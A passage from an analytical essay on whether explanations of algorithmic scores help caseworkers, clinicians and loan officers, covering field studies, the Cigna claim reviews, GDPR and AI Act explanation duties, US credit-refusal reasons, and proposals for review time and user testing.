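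Understanding the tool did not protect people from ordinary biases either. Snow asked participants to imagine closing the case of a child whom the tool rated as low risk, learning that the child had been abused, and receiving an almost identical case the next week. Several said they would treat the new case more cautiously, and some put this down to worry. Snow concedes that this could be called learning from experience. Seven of the nine participants who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this kind.

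A tool also takes up staff time before anyone reads its output. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at a child welfare agency where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms, one of which had begun as a mental health assessment. When the algorithms worked badly, the caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" to get decisions and paperwork back on track, with no extra time to do it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study adds that caseworkers had to support these systems without control over critical processes.

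An office working out whether staff have time to read explanations can easily overlook the time spent entering data. If each of the 16 questions in a Polish interview took half a minute, the recommended profile would appear after eight minutes. A caseworker with a fifteen-minute appointment would then have seven minutes left for both the decision and the client.

Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool, built around the effects of trauma on children, that led to better outcomes for families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so simplicity alone cannot explain its success.

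### Alerts in critical care and instructions in home care

Clinicians often encounter algorithms as alerts, such as warnings that a patient is about to deteriorate. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts*, interviewed 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care and took them through example scenarios. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, provided the explanations were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do.

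The clinicians expected to need explanations less as they got to know a system. Explanations helped establish trust at first, and after that the clinicians would judge the system by whether its alerts had been useful. They were not very concerned if two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate.

A busy clinician has less reason to read a system's explanations if the system is usually right. But a good record is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a patient unlike the previous ones, or after the system has changed. Explanations could be most useful in these cases, but by then the clinician may have stopped reading them.

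In the interviews, clinicians said what they think about explanations, but they may act differently in practice. When Nagendran and colleagues tracked intensive-care doctors' eye movements, the doctors' ratings of each explanation did not match how much they looked at it. Rahman and colleagues' finding that explanations matter less with familiarity therefore needs testing over months of real use.

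Observing care workers shows more directly how people read under pressure. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and watched six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts. According to one field note, "users often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". According to other notes, staff put up with more detail on quiet evening shifts but wanted only the main point at busy times, and too much explanation confused them. One nurse described going "on autopilot" after ten shifts in a row.

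These notes cover a handful of people, include no counts or timings, and concern instructions and documentation in general, not the output of a working AI system. Still, they suggest that the same person may read an explanation on one shift and skip it on the next, and that the first sentence matters a great deal. If the panel in a child-protection office began with "All four referrals came from one neighbour", a caseworker who read no further would still have the most useful fact.

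Some of the German staff felt more confident after a short, confidently worded explanation, even when they did not fully understand the system. A good first sentence may therefore also reassure people without informing them.

### Records of how long people look

Software could settle some of these questions by recording when someone opens an explanation and how long it stays on the screen. Researchers have timed people reading explanations in online experiments, but few published records show how often caseworkers, clinicians or loan officers open them at work, or for how long.

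The best-known figures on review time come from health insurance and do not involve explanations. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims for rejection when a treatment did not match the diagnoses the company accepted for it. Cigna's doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed they had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

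At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If a doctor had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, that would have used up the time for all hundred. The doctors can hardly have read the patients' files in more than a tiny share of cases.

Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Members of Congress asked the company for information, and patients in California sued it later that year.

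The doctors at Cigna were short of time only because the review process allowed them almost none. They could approve a whole batch of rejections at once without opening the files, so a better explanation of each rejection would have made no difference. The case also shows that average review times are worth publishing, even though they cannot prove that people understood a case, because a low enough average can prove that they did not.

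*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) draws on a record of whether child protection teams in a large county in the western United States had used a risk score. Use was recorded in 4,424 of 12,243 observations, or 36 per cent, where each observation covers one child in one referral. The county's software could display the score only in morning meetings, so 36 per cent is not the share of teams that chose to look. If all the recorded uses came from the 5,864 morning observations, teams would have used the score in 75 per cent of them and left it unused in about a quarter, even though it was a single coloured number. The record covers only use of the score, not how long anyone looked at it.

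### Why watching people cannot isolate the effect of access

People who consult a score or open an explanation differ from people who do not, and so do their cases. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams investigated 46 per cent of the observations where they had used the score and 39 per cent of the others. This gap does not show that the score made teams more inclined to investigate, because only morning teams could see it, and they investigated more of their cases overall (48 per cent, against 37 per cent in the afternoon). The mix of reports also differed slightly between morning and afternoon.

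Haim and Vaithianathan tried to address this by comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the county introduced the score in December 2021. They estimate that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, though a simple comparison of averages suggests an increase. Access also moved some families from formal investigations to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were modest and faded with time. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked precise records of which earlier meetings were held in the morning, so they could not fully check whether the two groups had followed similar trends before the score was introduced.

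Even a perfect version of that comparison would measure the effect of seeing a score, not of seeing the reasons for it. Douglas County randomised access to its score, but no team there saw the reasons either. In Poland, every job centre used the same hidden formula until a court case made it public for everyone at once, so caseworkers with access could not be compared with caseworkers without it.

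An office could separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score by showing the score for every referral and the reasons for a random half of them. Its software would need to record the caseworker's view before the panel of reasons appeared, whether they opened it, for how long, and what they finally decided. Caseworkers would have to know that their managers would not use the record to discipline them. Otherwise they might open the panel only because the software was recording it, and the office would learn little about whether the reasons helped.

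## What explanation laws require and what they can achieve

The law may require an office to supply reasons even if tests show that they do not help its staff. Laws in Europe and the United States set out who must receive an explanation and, in some cases, what it must contain, but none of the main ones requires proof that anyone understood it. Some give a right to the person who was refused a loan, while others are meant to help the employee who uses the system.

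### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

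An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that made the assessment, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

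Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more, and the company went to court to protect what it called a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna had to enforce that decision but thought the company had already done enough, so CK took the city to court.

The court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need, and the expert listed the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

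The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that CK had a right to an explanation. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would provide one, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The court based this partly on the GDPR's wording. Its language versions use words for "meaningful" that stress usefulness, relevance, importance or intelligibility, and the court decided that all of these senses count. Another article requires organisations to give such information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The court also considered the purpose of the right. People can contest an automated decision, but they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it.

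The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the customer can follow, however complex the calculation. In researchers' terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to understand. This is simple enough for a formula with three factors, but a short account of a model with 461 inputs has to leave out nearly all of them. The court did not say how to judge whether what remains is still accurate.

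### What a short explanation can leave out

The court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it may be enough to give the person a counterfactual, meaning an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose a company starts every customer at 20 points, adds 4 for each year at their current address (up to five years), and adds 10 if they have never missed a payment. The pass mark is 40. A customer has lived at the same address for three years, and the company's records show a missed payment. Their score is 20 + 12 + 0 = 32, so the company refuses them.

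The company could truthfully explain that five years at the same address would have been enough, since 20 + 20 = 40, or that the customer would have passed without the missed payment, since 20 + 12 + 10 = 42. If the missed payment is a clerical error, only the second explanation would help the customer discover it, and a customer who receives the first will probably wait two years.

A separate part of Article 15 reduces this risk. The Court of Justice pointed out that it gives people a right to the data itself so that they can check it. The customer could find the false entry if they asked for the data and read it.

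The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. It found that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. In these disputes, the customer may therefore receive a short explanation while an official with more time and expertise examines the formula.

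### Decisions that involve a person

Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, which leaves a large gap. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns that an organisation can add a human reviewer, treat the decision as no longer automated, and tell the affected person nothing about the system. That person may then never learn that there was a system to ask about.

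European guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, which means that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is harder to tell how strongly a caseworker draws on a score, especially if the office doesn't record what the caseworker thought before seeing it.

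This creates an odd incentive, because the more carefully a loan officer checks the score, the weaker the applicant's right to an explanation under this article. An applicant might still want to know about a score that influenced a careful decision. Levitina therefore proposes telling people in every case about automated systems, how much a human contributed, and how the human and the system interacted.

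### What the AI Act requires for staff

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the people who use automated systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply clear instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires the design to let people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override it. Organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to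 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles cover much that matters for a busy loan officer, but they set no minimum decision time or maximum caseload. They also concern what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. A bank could give its loan officers a manual, a training course and an override button, and still have officers who never look at the reasons for a score. Polish caseworkers, for example, could override their algorithm but rarely did.

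The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also loosened a duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. This is realistic, since nobody can guarantee what another person understands, but it also gives organisations less reason to check what their staff understand.

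### What the AI Act gives affected people

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

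A loan officer would therefore have to explain how the score affected the decision, as well as how the model produced the score. The score's effect may be hard to describe accurately. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviews experiments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and reports that algorithms change how people make decisions without their realising it. An officer may sincerely write that the score played a minor role when it determined the decision. The lender could check by recording the officer's view before and after the score appears.

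### Which duties have been postponed

The amending regulation postponed most of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit these duties for such products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

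The start date for Article 86 does not seem to have changed. The regulation's explanation of the new dates mentions only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 applies.

However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the regulation did postpone. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027. A customer could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. The customer's reading fits the list of postponed sections better, but the bank's argument is serious enough to leave the right uncertain until a court rules.

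| Duty | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system | From 2 August 2026 on the more natural reading |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, listed uses | The organisation and its staff | From 2 December 2027 |
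| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, regulated products | The organisation and its staff | From 2 August 2028 |

Some existing systems may avoid the new duties for longer. If a company put one unit of a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep supplying that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A lender that keeps an old credit model may therefore have fewer duties than a lender that switches to a more intelligible model.

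Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and achieved only a delay. People who want stronger duties could object to the delay for the opposite reason. Nobody can yet measure what Articles 13 and 14 achieve, so the case for or against them has to rest on experiments and on similar rules elsewhere.

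### Four reasons for refusing credit

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Telling an applicant that they did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

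Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score to refuse someone must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a key factor.

Four reasons are quick to read, but the commentary offers no experimental evidence that four is the right number. The best number probably depends on the model and on what the reader has to do. For example, most full justifications of the heart-disease score needed at least five factors. Four reasons could tell someone what to work on without showing that the decision followed from the facts.

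The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. In this invented example, those two comparisons give different reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 12 |
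| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 18 | 3 | 22 | 7 |

The applicant's main problem is a short time in their job when compared with people who barely passed, and a low income when compared with everyone. Both reasons are accurate, but an applicant told only the first would make different plans from one told only the second.

The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. This keeps the notice short, but the applicant would learn more from the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested, which would add about ten words.

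These notices go to applicants, who may read them at home without time pressure. Their format could still suit a loan officer, who might have time for four short reasons but not for a technical manual. But those reasons might not help the officer notice a wrong score, and the credit laws were not written for that purpose.

### Time for human review

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations should give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". It does not specify how long, because tasks differ. A reviewer can check at a glance whether a system has correctly labelled a photograph "person driving", but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The document does not interpret the law, so it does not itself create a duty to provide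 this time.

An organisation that buys a system to speed up decisions has a reason to keep reviews short. Suppose a loan decision takes 30 minutes without the system and 5 with it, but a proper review takes another 10. The review reduces the time saved from 25 minutes to 15. The system is still worth having, but a manager who promised the full 25 minutes will be reluctant to allow the review.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how managers' targets can undermine human review. Software compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, and differences often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The EDPS notes that staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system, so a better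 explanation would have given them understanding they already had.

More time alone may not be enough either, because a loan officer might use it to protect the bank's interests. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending experiments. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

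The EDPS warns that explanations can create false confidence, particularly in unusual cases, where oversight matters most. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Yet the EDPS also recommends that systems be explainable, and sees advantages in simple models such as decision trees for high-stakes decisions.

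The two pieces of advice are compatible if explanations are necessary for some checks but not enough to ensure them. A reviewer can't assess a score without any information about it. But given the antidepressant experiment, a law requiring short, clear reasons may not by itself make reviewers more accurate.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green goes further and argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He draws on 41 policy documents about government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about two American risk tools. Some documents restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that people can depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how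 it works, and avoid relying on it too much.

Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of this to work. People who can override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations do not help them use its advice better, and training does not eliminate automation bias. If reviewers can't do what the policy requires, it gives the public a false sense of security about a flawed system. It also shifts blame for mistakes from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

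The evidence on explanations partly supports this. Green cites five studies and concludes that explanations and transparency seem to make it harder for people to find mistakes. One of them, the apartment-price study, found only a small harm, and Haag's later meta-analysis found a slight average benefit. It is therefore safer to conclude that explanations do not reliably help than that they hinder, but even the weaker conclusion undermines a policy that depends on explanations.

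Green's main example of false security is the appeal by Eric Loomis, whose judge had considered an algorithm's risk assessment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in the algorithm but allowed judges to use it if they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the algorithm. Green points out that if a risk score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, discretion has not removed the problem.

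In the example about blame, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

These cases show that both problems occur, but not how common they are or whether oversight rules cause them. The Wisconsin court might have allowed the algorithm without any conditions, and a police chief can blame a detective whether or not a law requires human review. A better test would compare similar agencies with and without such a rule on how many flawed systems they adopted and whom they held responsible afterwards.

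### Checks before an agency buys the system

Green would keep people in these decisions but move the main safeguard to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that staff can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

The justification would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A routine decision could be mainly automatic if the algorithm was well tested. A decision that needs a lot of discretion would stay with people if the algorithm was poor. In all other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if careful research showed that it improved their decisions.

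A child-protection score would probably fall under this last rule. A caseworker has to weigh a child's safety against the harm of an investigation, which takes discretion, so even an accurate model would need evidence that it helps. Green proposes that developers run quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then test the system with practitioners, and monitor how staff use it after it is introduced.

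The proposal has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. But Green does not show that such approval leads to better algorithms or fewer harmful decisions. Councillors are also busy, and may approve a long report they have barely read. They do have an advantage over caseworkers, because they have to read only one report per system rather than a panel for every family.

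### When the user never reads the explanation

Supporters of disclosure can accept much of this and still defend explanation requirements, because caseworkers are not the only possible readers. The information may help someone appeal, a court decide the appeal, or an auditor find a pattern. Preparing it may also improve the system. Green partly agrees, since the proposal requires access to the source code, training data and development process so that experts can evaluate an algorithm.

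CK's case supports the claim about appeals. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her did not match the assessment that led the phone operator to refuse her, and the court in Vienna saw this as a sign that the information was wrong. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the difference. But more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in October 2019 and the European one in February 2025, and the court in Vienna still had to decide exactly what the company must disclose. Very few people would go through all that for a two-year phone contract worth 240 euros, although others can now rely on the result.

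A right to an explanation also helps only people who ask for one. If 5 per cent of wrongly refused applicants asked for reasons, half of those found the error, and half of those appealed successfully, the right would correct about one wrongful refusal in eighty. These figures are hypothetical, and organisations seldom have to publish the real ones. Regulators could require lenders to report how many people ask for explanations, how many appeal, and how many succeed.

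Auditors do not have to wait for a complaint, and the evidence that access helps them is stronger. The apartment-price researchers, for example, found the flaw by reading the formula. But auditors often learn more from running a system than from reading its explanations. Auditors who had only the written reasons would have missed the effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found, so a law should also let auditors test the system.

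Auditors can also study the people who use a system. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95 per cent of the time. This could mean that the system is good or that officers rarely question it. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how often officers followed it when it was wrong.

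The claim that disclosure improves design is plausible but harder to test. Levitina points out that organisations sometimes don't understand their own systems well enough to explain them. A duty to explain could force them to learn how those systems work, and a lender that has to give four specific reasons may avoid a model that can't supply them. But all American lenders have the same duty, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. Organisations may also do the minimum needed to look compliant, which Levitina calls "compliance washing".

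### Comparing the remedies

Lawmakers who want explanations to help busy decision-makers have several options besides requiring more disclosure.

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasons | Busy people often read only the first line | They can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Warnings on unusual cases | A warning removed most of the harm from visible weights | Someone has to identify the unusual cases |
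| Protected review time | People rejected more wrong advice when they had longer | Staff may not use the time to check |
| Tests with real users | They measure whether staff catch errors | They are expensive, and people may try harder in a test |

Shorter reasons are the easiest to provide, and the law already encourages them for affected people. For staff, a law could require the explanation to begin with a fact they can check, rather than the factor with the largest score. A person or a system would have to judge which fact matters most, and a wrong choice would do more harm if nobody read further.

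The usefulness of warnings depends on how well an office can detect unusual cases. Suppose a model is badly wrong about 20 of 1,000 cases, and a detector flags 15 of those along with 5 per cent of the other 980. That produces 15 + 49 = 64 warnings, of which nearly one in four is justified. If the detector flags 20 per cent of the other cases instead, there are 211 warnings and only one in fourteen is justified. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. A law that only required warnings could encourage companies to flag almost everything to protect themselves from blame.

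A good detector would also reduce the time needed for review. Giving ten protected minutes to each of 64 flagged cases would take about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But the other five errors would get no extra time, so the office would still need to review a random sample of the unflagged cases. The EDPS suggests something similar, with more sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It cautions that reviewing a sample afterwards may catch a mistake only after it has hurt someone.

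A fixed minimum for protected review time would be hard to enforce, because an employee can leave a page open for two minutes without reading it. It may work better to ban targets that make a proper review impossible and to publish average review times. Companies would then find it hard to defend an average like the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna.

Tests with real users come closest to measuring what the other remedies are supposed to achieve. A useful test would give caseworkers their normal workload and include some scores the testers know are wrong. It would measure how many of those scores the caseworkers correct, how many accurate scores they reject, and how long they take. A quiz about how the model works would be easier to run, but the earlier experiments give little reason to think people who pass it will also catch errors.

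Such tests need a lot of cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of wrong scores that people catch, testers need about 390 wrong scores for each version of the panel. With 20 caseworkers per version, each must review about 20 wrong scores, which means about 100 cases if one score in five is wrong. At eight minutes a case, that takes more than 13 hours. The number of cases needed is probably higher, because answers from the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. A software company or national agency could afford such a test but a small county could not, so it would make sense to put the duty on the company that sells the system.

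Testing could continue after the system is in use. Airport X-ray software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the image of a bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this practice to keep reviewers attentive. A lender could similarly give its reviewers invented applications with wrong scores, though it would have to remove them before they affected anyone.

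Levitina wants organisations to assess their human reviewers as part of the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for many automated decisions. That would put user testing into an existing legal process. But if the assessment grades individual caseworkers, it could shift blame for poor results to front-line staff, as Green fears. If half the caseworkers miss the same wrong score when they have eight minutes for each case, the fault probably lies with the panel or the workload, and the organisation should have to change those before it uses the system.
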